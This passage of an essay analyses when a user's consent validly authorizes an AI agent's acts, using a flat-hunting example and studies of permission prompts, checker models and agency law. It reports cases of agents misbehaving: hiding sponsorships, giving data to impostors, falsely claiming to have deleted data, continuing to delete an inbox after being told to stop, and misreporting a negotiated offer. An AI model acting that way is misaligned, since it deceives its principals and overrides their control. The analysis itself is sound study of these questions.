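The scope of an agent's authority can be wide and still be bounded. Ana may give the agent wide powers if she understands how wide they are, and Mateescu asks only that the authority be proportionate to the user's understanding. The instruction "Do whatever it takes to get us a flat" fails this condition because she cannot tell whether it covers borrowing money in her name.

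A person can validly agree to less oversight. A politician who puts her investments in a blind trust agrees not to see what the trustee does with them, but she can still end the arrangement, and she knows in general what trustees do. Ana needs to know enough about the agent's conduct to decide whether to keep using the agent. If it hides that it has been offering landlords six months' rent in advance, her failure to stop it is not evidence that she is willing to let it do so.

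The fifth condition is the most doubtful. People validly agree to things that weaken their skills, such as relying on satellite navigation or paying an accountant. Ana may not want to become good at reading leases, and an agent that made her practise would be a nuisance. The evidence is also thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich, which found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. The survey did not study delegation to agents, and its correlation does not show which caused which. Mateescu accepts that the long-term effects are still an open question.

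The strongest argument for the condition concerns consent given later. Suppose Ana uses an agent for ten years to choose her homes, insurance and loans. Her first consent was informed, but by the tenth year she may be unable to judge the agent's reports, which would make renewing its powers a formality. This does not invalidate her original consent, but it gives her a reason to make some decisions herself, and gives a provider a reason to explain the agent's powers again when asking her to renew them.

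### The delegation envelope

An agent also needs a way to apply limits to acts that nobody listed beforehand. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", a region of possible actions that the principal has authorized in advance. An action is inside if it passes four tests, which they write as predicates:

D = {a in A : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)}

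Here A is the set of actions available to the agent. The semantic predicate σ is true if the action is part of the task, the evidentiary predicate ε if it rests on acceptable evidence, the procedural predicate π if the method is permitted, and the institutional predicate ι if the agent has the authority to take it. In the flat search, paying a deposit might satisfy σ because Ana asked for a flat, but fail ε because the listing is three weeks old. It would fail π if the agent paid by an unprotected bank transfer against her instructions, and ι if she had let the agent search but not spend.

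The agent acts inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooking a business trip may place a hold on a same-cabin domestic fare that costs up to $200 more, but may not buy the ticket.

Real instructions are rarely clear enough for yes-or-no tests, so they add a probabilistic form. An action a is inside if

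Pr[σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The probability is that all four predicates hold together. If the agent puts the first at 0.99 and the other three at 0.98 each, and these are independent, the joint probability is about 0.93. Suppose it reaches the same figure for three different acts:

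| Act | Joint probability | Threshold | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a landlord an enquiry | 0.93 | 0.70 | Sends it |
| Pay a £400 holding deposit | 0.93 | 0.95 | Asks Ana |
| Sign the lease | 0.93 | 0.99 | Asks Ana |

Armesto and Kolb leave the thresholds open. One way to set them is to compare the cost of asking, c, with the loss, L, if the agent acts without authority. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)·L, where p is the joint probability, so it is worthwhile only if p > 1 − c/L. If an interruption costs Ana the equivalent of £5, the threshold is 0.9875 for a lost £400 deposit and about 0.9998 for a year's rent of £28,800. The thresholds in the table are therefore too lenient for both. No agent could judge an ambiguous instruction that finely, so it should always ask before signing.

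Ana either permitted a payment or she did not, so a 0.96 probability that she permitted it does not amount to permission. Even if every estimate were accurate, about four in a hundred such payments would lack her authority. She could fix this by agreeing beforehand that the agent may act on good but imperfect evidence, knowing roughly how often it will be wrong, but she can accept that risk only for herself.

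Errors also accumulate. If each of ten independent acts has a 95% chance of being authorized, the chance that all ten are authorized is only 60%. And acts that are each permitted may be forbidden in combination, as when an organization lets someone draft a payment or approve one, but not both. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a constraint on whole sequences of actions. Without it, an agent with permission to pay holding deposits of up to £400 could pay five of them in an afternoon.

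The framework is a proposal that its authors have not tested. They also warn that an "authorized" action is only one that complies with the policy in force, and that policy may be bad. It may also come from the wrong person, as it would if Ana alone set the limits for all four flat-hunters.

### Who estimates the probability

If the agent itself estimates the probability, it partly decides how much power it has. It may be overconfident. Worse, training that rewards finished tasks could raise its estimates, because an agent gets more done when it thinks it has permission. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such measures can be miscalibrated or gamed. They propose testing for unauthorized acts and needless questions together, because an agent can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

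A separate checker is a partial remedy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second AI model that reviews the coding agent's riskier actions before they take effect. The checker reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order to fix it.

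Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, has not clearly permitted it to overwrite the change's recorded history. Whether a request covers an action is Dougherty's question about scope. Anthropic reports finding no way to fix the problem through better instructions without doing more harm than good.

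Fixed limits avoid the estimate. A payment system that blocks any transfer above £400 without Ana's password does not depend on the agent's interpretation of what she meant. Limits given only as instructions are weaker because the agent has to interpret them and may not follow them.

### How people answer permission requests

Asking Ana solves the problem only if her answer reflects her judgment. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose agents request permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's engineering post reports that users accept 93% of such requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless and should be accepted.

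The announcement also reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the checker the default. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to reconcile with the idea that each approval expresses a considered decision.

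People describe their own behavior more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Still, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

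Some requests give people little information to base a decision on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request may show a short command that runs a script but not what the script will do. Ana would be in the same position if a message asked her to "approve document 4".

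In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer of an AI agent's excessive actions than people who reviewed every action. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through eighteen everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those that an AI model passed on to them, and a third first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed everything and 54% for those helped by the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% remained reliable.

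Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and then tended to say yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. Some of these approvals may still have been valid. The requests described each action in plain language, and someone who agrees to a $12 travel insurance policy she never asked for may simply want it, in which case her approval extends the agent's authority. The finding is more worrying for actions such as reading private messages. Of the rule-writers who received that request, 74% approved it, compared with 35% of those asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" did not see the request.

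People may make better decisions when asked to approve a whole plan instead of each step. According to Anthropic, users who reject only 3% of individual requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with, but people can also more easily have a view on "offer up to £2,400 for these three flats" than on each of forty messages. Experienced users also seem to shift from approving each action to watching the agent work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

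These findings support automatic checking as protection, but a checker can protect users who haven't authorized it. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans have started with the checker switched on unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Anthropic notifies users and lets them change the setting. Someone who ignores the notice is safer if the checker works as well as Anthropic claims, but she has let a second decision-maker judge what she authorized without quite agreeing to it. Mateescu lists authority that arises from default settings as a failure of authorization.

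### When a condition fails

Ana can attach conditions to her permission, such as "sign if the rent includes heating". If heating is listed as an extra charge and the agent signs anyway, it has acted outside her consent. The case is harder if heating is listed as included and the landlord confirms this, but the rent doesn't actually include it. If Ana's intention determines the scope of her consent, she never permitted this lease. On Dougherty's view, the agent plausibly had permission, because all the evidence it could reasonably gather suggested that she meant her words to cover this flat. She would have a complaint against the landlord.

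Consent can also depend on conditions that later become impossible to meet. In an example from *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025), this happens after an AI agent lends out its owner's car on strict conditions. In Apeiron's model, consent involves two parties, an action, a stated goal, and a set of norms that must include at least one authorization and one commitment by the recipient. It ends when the authorization expires, the parties withdraw their agreement, the recipient fulfils the commitment and reaches the goal, or someone violates a norm.

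Ending consent when its conditions fail works well for continuing permissions. Ana let the agent read her email to find a flat, so its access should end once she has one, even if she forgets to switch it off. But ending consent at any violation seems too strict. If the agent sends one message after nine in the evening against her wishes, that message is unauthorized, but it would be strange for the agent to lose permission to cancel tomorrow's viewing as a result. Similarly, someone who has borrowed a car may need permission to drive it back after the conditions of the loan fail.

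Completed acts are different because their authorization depends on whether the condition held when the agent acted. Suppose Ana authorized the agent to sign a lease "as long as I still have the job in Leeds", and she loses the job a week after it signs. The signature remains authorized, so she has to keep the lease or negotiate an end to it. If she had lost the job the day before, the agent would have needed a new decision from her before signing.

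### When withdrawal costs too much

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a personal assistant that acts under a "standing, revocable mandate", meaning authority that lasts across tasks until the principal withdraws it. Ferreira distinguishes revoking this authority from shutting the agent down. The customer may have the power to revoke it, while the vendor has the power to shut the agent down. If the customer revokes permission but the agent keeps bargaining on the vendor's servers, it still has operative control but no authorization.

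Dougherty and Ichikawa hold that a person can withdraw consent without the other party noticing. If Ana's message "stop, don't sign anything" is delayed and the agent signs two minutes after she sends it, the agent signs without permission, although perhaps nobody is to blame. A stop button that works immediately prevents this delay. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

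Being able to withdraw is not enough if withdrawing would be ruinous. People often treat continued use as continued consent, but it shows less about consent when leaving costs more. Suppose Ana stays whenever the agent's control bothers her less than the cost of withdrawing. If withdrawing costs £30, her staying shows that she minds the agent's control by less than £30. If it costs £1,600, because the agent has paid four deposits of £400 that she would forfeit, she may be deeply unhappy and still stay. Hume describes the extreme case of a passenger at sea, who can leave the ship only by jumping overboard and dying.

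The source of a loss from dismissing the agent matters as well as its size. Some losses come from the task itself. If Ana dismisses the agent halfway through a negotiation, she may lose the flat, but nobody has wronged her. Other losses come from commitments she knowingly authorized, such as the lease. Regretting those doesn't mean she was under unauthorized control, because ending the agent's power over future decisions doesn't cancel past ones.

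The case is different when the party in control deliberately makes leaving harder so that it can keep control. A provider might delete all of Ana's correspondence with landlords if she leaves, or charge a fee unrelated to its own losses. This resembles coercion by the party that relies on her consent. Control that persists for this reason is unauthorized from the time Ana wants to end it, even if she never presses the button.

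Disclosure in advance makes some charges acceptable, because Ana can weigh a £30 cancellation fee before she starts. But it does not justify every charge. A person who agreed in March to pay £5,000 to leave may have had no idea what the agent would be doing by June. If the agent is to keep making new decisions in her name, she needs a way to stop it that she can afford to use.

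## Whose interests the agent serves

A spending limit and a working stop button still leave an agent plenty of choice. Suppose two flats suit Ana equally well, one at £2,200 a month and the other at £2,350, and her limit is £2,400. The agent signs for the more expensive one because a letting portal pays the agent's provider £300 for every lease. It has stayed within the limit, but Ana will pay £1,800 more over the year. Lawyers have long faced this problem with human agents such as brokers and solicitors, and their main answer is a duty of loyalty.

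### Authority and duties in agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out rules that courts have developed. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they widely rely on it. English law has broadly similar doctrines.

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. This authority covers unlisted acts that are necessary or incidental to her objectives. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that agents must therefore interpret their instructions reasonably and must sometimes ask the principal for clarification. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists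 also recognize the problem of incomplete instructions. The legal test resembles Dougherty's view of consent, since both depend on the recipient's evidence of what the other person wants.

Ana can also end up owing rent under a lease she told the agent not to sign. If she has written to the landlord, "My agent is handling everything," he may reasonably conclude that it can sign for her. The agent then has apparent authority, and the lease binds her. The landlord's belief must come from something Ana did, so an agent cannot acquire this authority just by claiming to have it. Apparent authority protects people who deal with agents in good faith and puts the loss on the person whose conduct misled them. But it doesn't show that Ana consented, and she still has a complaint against whoever let the agent ignore her instruction.

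If the agent signs the lease without authority and Ana accepts it anyway once she knows the material facts, she ratifies it, and the law treats the signature as if she had authorized it at the time. She can't accept only the clauses she likes. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a court might look for ratification when a company whose AI agent makes transactions for customers has exceeded its authority. Ratification makes Ana responsible for the rent, but the agent still had no permission when it signed. She may also have accepted only because the other flats were gone by the time she found out.

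These doctrines determine when an agent's acts bind the principal. What makes it reasonable to give an agent broad powers is a set of duties about how he uses them:

- **Loyalty:** he must act for the principal's benefit. He may not profit secretly from her transactions, help the other side, compete with her, or use her confidential information for himself or others.
- **Care:** he must show the competence and diligence normal for agents in his position.
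- **Obedience:** he must stay within his authority and follow lawful instructions.
- **Disclosure:** he must make reasonable efforts to tell her facts that he knows she would want, or that matter to his duties.

The duty of loyalty means that a principal does not have to anticipate every way an agent might exploit a gap in her instructions. A human agent who secretly took the portal's £300 would be in breach even if Ana had never mentioned commissions. She can let him choose a flat without approving each step because he must act in her interests and she can recover money from him if he does not.

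### Whether an AI agent can take on these duties

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this arrangement does not transfer to AI.

1. Agency law presupposes an identifiable agent who owes the principal loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and who answers for breaches.
2. Model trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does, and none of them clearly fills the agent's role.
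3. AI agents cannot reliably perform the four duties.
4. Liability does not deter software, and a user whom it harms will struggle to prove which company was at fault.
5. So AI agents are not ready to be agents in the legal sense, and users should not expect the protection that comes with one.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, makes much the same case, partly in the same words, so it is not independent support.

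The second premise rests on how companies build these systems. A trainer sets the model's parameters, a developer adds standing instructions that users rarely see, and a host may filter the model's output. Human agents also often work for firms with their own interests, but a client usually knows that her adviser has an employer, and the employer cannot rewrite how the adviser thinks.

For the third premise, Cheong and colleagues rely on other researchers' tests. On loyalty, they cite Wu and colleagues, who found that most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Some models promoted payday loans when a company instructed them to. Shapira and colleagues found that AI agents handed over 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. On disclosure, the same team describes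 an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names, when it had removed them from one memory file but still had them in its current session.

On care, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 leading agents and found that they had become more accurate over eighteen months without becoming correspondingly more reliable, so an agent that solved a task once might fail at it the next time. AI agents also have no profession whose ordinary practice a court could use to decide what counts as careful. On obedience, several studies found that models miss more of a user's constraints as the number of constraints grows. Agents also have trouble telling who is instructing them. In one of Shapira's cases, someone gained administrator access just by using a fake display name.

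These results show that AI agents often breach the duties, not that they are unable to perform them. Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures may look different within a year. Some of their standards are also demanding. They object that a model's stated reasoning does not faithfully record how it reached its answer, but people's explanations of their own choices are often unreliable too, and solicitors can still owe a duty of disclosure.

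The fourth premise does not depend on how capable the models are. A human agent who cheats may lose money, clients or a licence, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. Kolt reaches the same conclusion about penalties and warns that an AI agent built to care about its own money would have the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt does not see monitoring as an easy substitute, because people use agents to avoid supervising every step, and the agents may act too fast for anyone to follow.

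### Duties for the company

The duties could be placed on the company that supplies the agent. A solicitor who drafts a contract with software remains answerable for it, and the software's own loyalty is not at issue. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself treats this as the only plausible way to apply agency law, with the provider as the legal agent and fully responsible for what its software does. Stanford Law School likewise describes the customer as a principal who delegates to the provider.

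This meets much of the fourth premise, because a company has money and a reputation to lose and can change its product. It also makes having many contributors less of a problem, because Ana would have a claim against the company she dealt with, and that company could pursue its suppliers.

But companies can weaken such duties by contract. American courts generally allow this if the principal consents, and Ana may "consent" by clicking to accept terms she has not read. Legislators have limited such waivers in some professions. California, for example, requires talent agents to have a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers. But no comparable statute covers most of the work people now give to AI agents, such as managing email. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that providers could keep fewer logs to avoid liability, or make users approve actions so that any bad result looks like the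 user's own decision. The second tactic would be especially unfair because people pay so little attention to approval requests.

Even so, the reply seems right, within limits. The obstacles arise because companies can avoid obligations, and legislators could close those gaps without waiting for better models. Until they do, the validity of Ana's consent depends a good deal on what she has been led to expect. She can validly use a tool that owes her no loyalty, as people do when they use a search engine. But a provider that advertises "your personal agent" and disclaims every duty in its terms invites trust it does not intend to honour. Cheong and colleagues want builders to state plainly that their systems are not fiduciaries, meaning agents with a legal duty of loyalty. If Ana knew this, she would have good reason to give the agent narrower powers, since she would have to rely on her instructions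 for the protection that loyalty normally gives.

### The agent paid by a letting portal

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers of AI agents, who have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that supposedly act for the user. Lee thinks agency law currently lacks adequate tools for handling them, but would adapt the law instead of abandoning it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term more broadly, to include platform providers and advertisers. The letting portal is a shadow principal in this broader sense, because it has some control over which flat Ana gets and she has not authorized that control.

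This may void Ana's consent to the delegation or may only wrong her, depending on what the provider does with the portal's money and what it tells her.

| What the agent does | What Ana knows | Her consent to the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Searches only the portal's flats | That it does so | Valid, for a narrower search |
| Searches only the portal's flats | Nothing about coverage | Probably valid, though the provider wrongs her |
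| Searches everywhere and ignores the commission | Nothing about the commission | Valid, though the provider profits secretly |
| Favours the portal's flats because of the commission | Nothing about the commission | Not valid, on the better view |
| Favours the portal's flats because of the commission | The payment and its effect on the choice | Valid |

The difficult case is a hidden commission that affects the agent's choice. There is a reasonable argument that Ana's consent is still valid. She met the minimal standard of understanding when she agreed that the agent could commit her to a lease of up to £2,400 a month, and the agent stayed within that limit. Most people also realize that somebody must be paying for a free service. On this view, the provider has cheated her and should hand over the £300 and compensate her, but the agent had her permission to sign.

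This argument is flawed because Ana's permission specified a purpose as well as a range of rents. She allowed the agent to choose a flat *for her*. The provider knew that she would understand the arrangement this way, and knew that its agent was also choosing for the portal. Its silence therefore misled her about whom the agent was serving, which was the central fact in the delegation. A general suspicion that free services make money somehow would not have corrected this, because she might have expected advertisements and still trusted the agent's choice. So the provider cannot rely on her consent, even though every act fell within the limits she set.

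If the landlord knew nothing of the commission, he did not deceive Ana and had good reason to accept the signature. The lease therefore plausibly still binds her, as Ben's did when the threat came from someone other than his landlord. If the landlord had arranged the payment himself, he could not fairly hold her to the lease.

"Void" may also be too blunt a word for Ana's agreement with the provider. Contract law generally treats an agreement obtained by fraud as voidable, meaning that the victim can cancel it or keep it. If Ana discovers the commission and decides that she likes the flat and the agent anyway, it would be odd to tell her that she cannot keep the arrangement.

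A user's consent can be valid even if the agent has leanings she does not know about. Every AI agent has some, so if all hidden influence defeated consent, perhaps nobody would ever have validly delegated to one. Unlike a provider that hides a commission it negotiated, a provider that has never noticed its agent's accidental preference for long leases has deceived nobody about it. Ana's consent can still be valid if she is unaware of that preference, as it is when she is unaware of a human agent's quirks, provided that she has honest information about how well the provider has tested the agent. Once the provider discovers the preference and says nothing, its position begins to resemble the commission case.

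### Serving two sides or several clients

Human agents may take on conflicts of interest only under certain conditions. Under the Restatement, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must deal fairly and in good faith with each, tell each that he also acts for the other, and disclose the other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. A principal must consent to a specific transaction, or to a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship, rather than to disloyal conduct in general. A line in Ana's terms saying that "the provider may have conflicts of interest" would therefore do very little to establish valid consent.

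Lawyers face stricter rules, and a client's consent does not always allow them to act despite a conflict of interest. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have adopted with variations. Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if acting for one client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that her other duties or her own interests will materially limit her work for a client. She may continue only if she reasonably believes she can represent each affected client competently and diligently, the law allows it, and the clients are not making claims against each other in the same proceeding. Each affected client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing.

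Rule 1.8(g) deals with offers to several clients at once. If Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev later claimed their deposits back through one lawyer, and the landlord offered £3,000 to settle all four claims, the lawyer could not accept just because most of them were pleased. Each client would have to be told what all the claims were and how each person would share in the settlement, and then consent in a signed document. These requirements matter because the offer might be good for Ana only because Dev was getting almost nothing. Rule 1.8(f), which covers payment by someone other than the client, is the closest match to the letting portal. The client must give informed consent, and the payer may not interfere with the lawyer's judgement or her duty of confidentiality.

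These rules do not bind AI providers, but they show what informed consent to a conflict requires. AI makes one kind of conflict more likely, because a single company may supply the agents on both sides of a bargain, as Kolt notes. Kolt doubts that a popular system could obtain specific consent from all its principals, who may number in the millions. For a single lease, though, it would need to ask only the people on whose behalf it was acting in that transaction, and software can ask them quickly. Before Ana gives an agent power to choose and sign, the provider would have to tell her at least:

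- who pays the provider, how much, and for what;
- which flats the agent leaves out, and whether money affects how it ranks the rest;
- whether the provider also acts for the landlord, and whether the landlord's agent can learn her maximum rent;
- what else the provider does with her payslips and messages;
- which model represents her, and whether other customers get a more capable one;
- whether any company accepts a duty of loyalty to her.

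Few users would read a page of such facts at sign-up, just as few read other standard terms. Ana would learn more from a sentence beside the proposed flat: "We receive £300 if you take this one, and a similar flat elsewhere costs £150 a month less." Kolt also discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent has to explain how its actions served the user. That would help Ana when she suspects a conflict of interest but cannot see the provider's records. Cheong and colleagues propose that providers log whenever their own rules or incentives override a user's goals, so that an investigator could check the log.

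### Whether people notice poor representation

Disclosure would matter less if people could tell from the results that an agent was serving them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on whether they can. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace in which agents based on its Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each participant received a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one participant ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

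Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which model they had. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody lost goods or money by having the weaker model.

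In the mixed runs, participants with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Comparing the same items across runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so Ana could not count on firmer instructions to make up for a weak agent.

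Participants rated individual deals as almost equally fair with either model, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. They also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

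That may be true, but the ranking is weak support for it. More people preferred the Opus results than not, but with only 28 participants, at least 20 would have had to prefer them for the difference to be statistically significant. Some may also have cared more about getting a book they wanted than about saving three dollars, in which case they had little to notice. The fairness ratings are more informative. The participants could also compare four sets of results side by side, whereas Ana will see one lease. She could get a comparison by giving the same instructions to a second agent from an unconnected provider.

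Ana would have more trouble detecting a false report. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents in which software appears to have played the users too, includes a case where two agents divide hats, books and a ball. The other side offers the user both hats and keeps the rest. The user's agent reports that the user will get both hats and the ball, and the user approves. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it then recognized its mistake, but it blamed the system in its next message. This one example does not show how often such things happen, but the user never agreed to the actual offer, even though a log would show an approval. If Ana's app displayed the landlord's own offer next to the agent's summary, she would have a chance to spot the difference before she said yes.

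## What a principal cannot authorize

A principal can pass on only the powers and permissions that she holds, so even an honest agent that works only for Ana may lack permission for some of what she asks. If she tells it to send a landlord the bank statements that Emil emailed to her, it has her permission but not his. The principle comes from property law, where the maxim *nemo dat quod non habet* ("nobody gives what he does not have") means that a thief who sells a bicycle generally cannot make the buyer its owner.

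Ana can therefore release people from duties they owe her, but not from duties they owe Emil. She cannot authorize her agent to deceive a landlord, because she may not deceive the landlord herself. She may vote in an election, but she may not delegate her vote to software. To delegate a decision, she needs both the power to make it and the power to let someone else make it, and for some decisions, including her vote, she has only the first.

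A patient who hires a surgeon gives only permission to cut her body, which is hers to give. The surgeon's licence comes from a regulator, so surgery is consistent with the maxim that no one can give what they do not have, even though the patient has no licence to operate herself. Property law does have exceptions to the maxim, which let an innocent buyer keep goods that the seller did not own. Like apparent authority, these exceptions settle who bears a loss after something has gone wrong, and they do not show that the seller had a right to sell.

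### When a bystander has to agree

Singh imagines an agent that posts a photograph of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice can consent for herself, but the agent must also get her friends' consent, "explicitly or otherwise". Singh's general rule is that, ideally, anyone whom an action harms or might harm must consent to it.

Like Farzulla's rule about everyone with a stake, this is too demanding, because it would give rival applicants a veto over Ana's lease. A narrower rule fits better with the idea that people consent by waiving claims. Under that rule, the agent needs a person's consent when its act would otherwise violate that person's claim. People without such a claim may still deserve notice or fair treatment.

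Alice's friends probably have a claim, because they posed in her kitchen for a picture they expected her to keep or share among them, and posting it shows them to strangers. A passer-by in the background of a street photograph has a weaker claim, since anyone could have seen him there, though blurring his face would take almost no effort.

Several people in the flat search are in similar positions.

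| Person | What the agent does | What it owes that person |
|---|---|---|
| Emil | Sends his bank statements to a landlord | His consent, for this landlord and this purpose |
| The sitting tenant | Records a viewing through Ana's phone | Her consent, since the viewing takes place in her home |
| A clerk at the letting agency | Writes to him in Ana's name | Notice that software is writing |
| A rival couple | Applies for the same flat | Fair treatment, such as not booking viewings just to keep them out |

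Notice is enough for the clerk. He has a claim not to be misled, but not a claim to hear only from humans, and he can easily adjust once he knows he is dealing with software. Notice does less for the sitting tenant, because telling her about the recording gives her no real choice if she can avoid it only by leaving her own kitchen.

AI agents make such cases common because they take in so much about people who never use them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around one user and identifies 118 risks that arise when other people become involved. An assistant may pick up bystanders through a microphone or camera, or read about them in the user's messages, calendar and documents. An agent can then combine scattered details into a sensitive conclusion. Emil might message Ana in March about a hospital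 appointment and in May about unpaid leave. Ana may never connect the two, but an agent checking whether he would make a reliable guarantor could. Emil did not consent to an assessment of his health when he sent Ana those messages.

Few tools exist for asking bystanders for consent. Of the 118 risks, the studies had built or tested a response to 32, only proposed one for 70, and recorded none for 16. The working measures that affect bystanders mostly keep them out of the data, for example by filtering out incidental voices. One system for shared virtual-reality work crops the headset camera's images and asks the user to confirm before uploading them, but the user cannot waive a bystander's claims. Real-time consent, visible recording signals and ways for bystanders to opt out are still mostly proposals.

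These figures reflect what researchers have written about, not how often people come to harm, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. Still, filtering out a person's voice may often be better than asking for their consent. A person whose voice never enters the system has nothing to consent to, whereas an agent that seeks everyone's consent must first detect who is present. Chen and colleagues warn that privacy controls that adapt to the surroundings may themselves require more observation.

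### The delegation principle

Ana cannot waive a company's claims any more than she can waive Emil's. When her agent logs in to a letting portal with her account, it uses the company's servers. The company has already agreed to serve Ana, so the dispute is about whether that agreement covers her agent.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that it ordinarily should. Their delegation principle holds that anyone entitled to use an online service should be allowed to use it through a properly authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking. The argument runs roughly as follows:

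1. An authorized delegate claims nothing new, because it exercises an entitlement that the principal already has.
2. So if Ana may use the portal, her agent's use of it is her own use by other means.
3. A platform can have good reason to stop a customer from passing her access to another person, who might get for free what he would otherwise have paid for.
4. An AI agent gets no private benefit from the access and would never have been a customer itself.
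5. Choosing an agent is therefore like choosing a browser, and platforms should not make access depend on the browser.
6. So a platform should need a good reason to block an agent that a user has authorized.

The first premise is true of delegation in general, but we can't infer from it what Ana is entitled to. A gym membership lets her use the pool but not send a cousin in her place. If the portal agreed to serve only people who browse by hand, Ana never had the access her agent is requesting. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, but the relative steps in because the patient can't decide, and Ana can browse for herself. Their case is stronger when applied to which conditions platforms may fairly impose. Requiring customers to click every button themselves does little to protect the portal if the agent behaves as a customer would.

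Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent answering a single request may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. A portal that agreed to show Ana some listings has some reason to say it did not agree to that much traffic, even though Ana could have opened each page herself.

The claim about private benefit is true of the software but doubtful for the company that supplies it, which may earn subscriptions or commissions or collect training data. Pattison and colleagues reply that an agent collecting training data has gone beyond what its user authorized, but this doesn't address subscriptions or commissions. The browser comparison offers a better answer. Browser makers also profit from people's visits to shops, and few would say that this entitles a shop to refuse a browser. The test is whether the provider takes something from the platform that the user would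 not have got by visiting it herself, as it would if it used Ana's account to copy listings for a rival portal.

### What platforms say in reply

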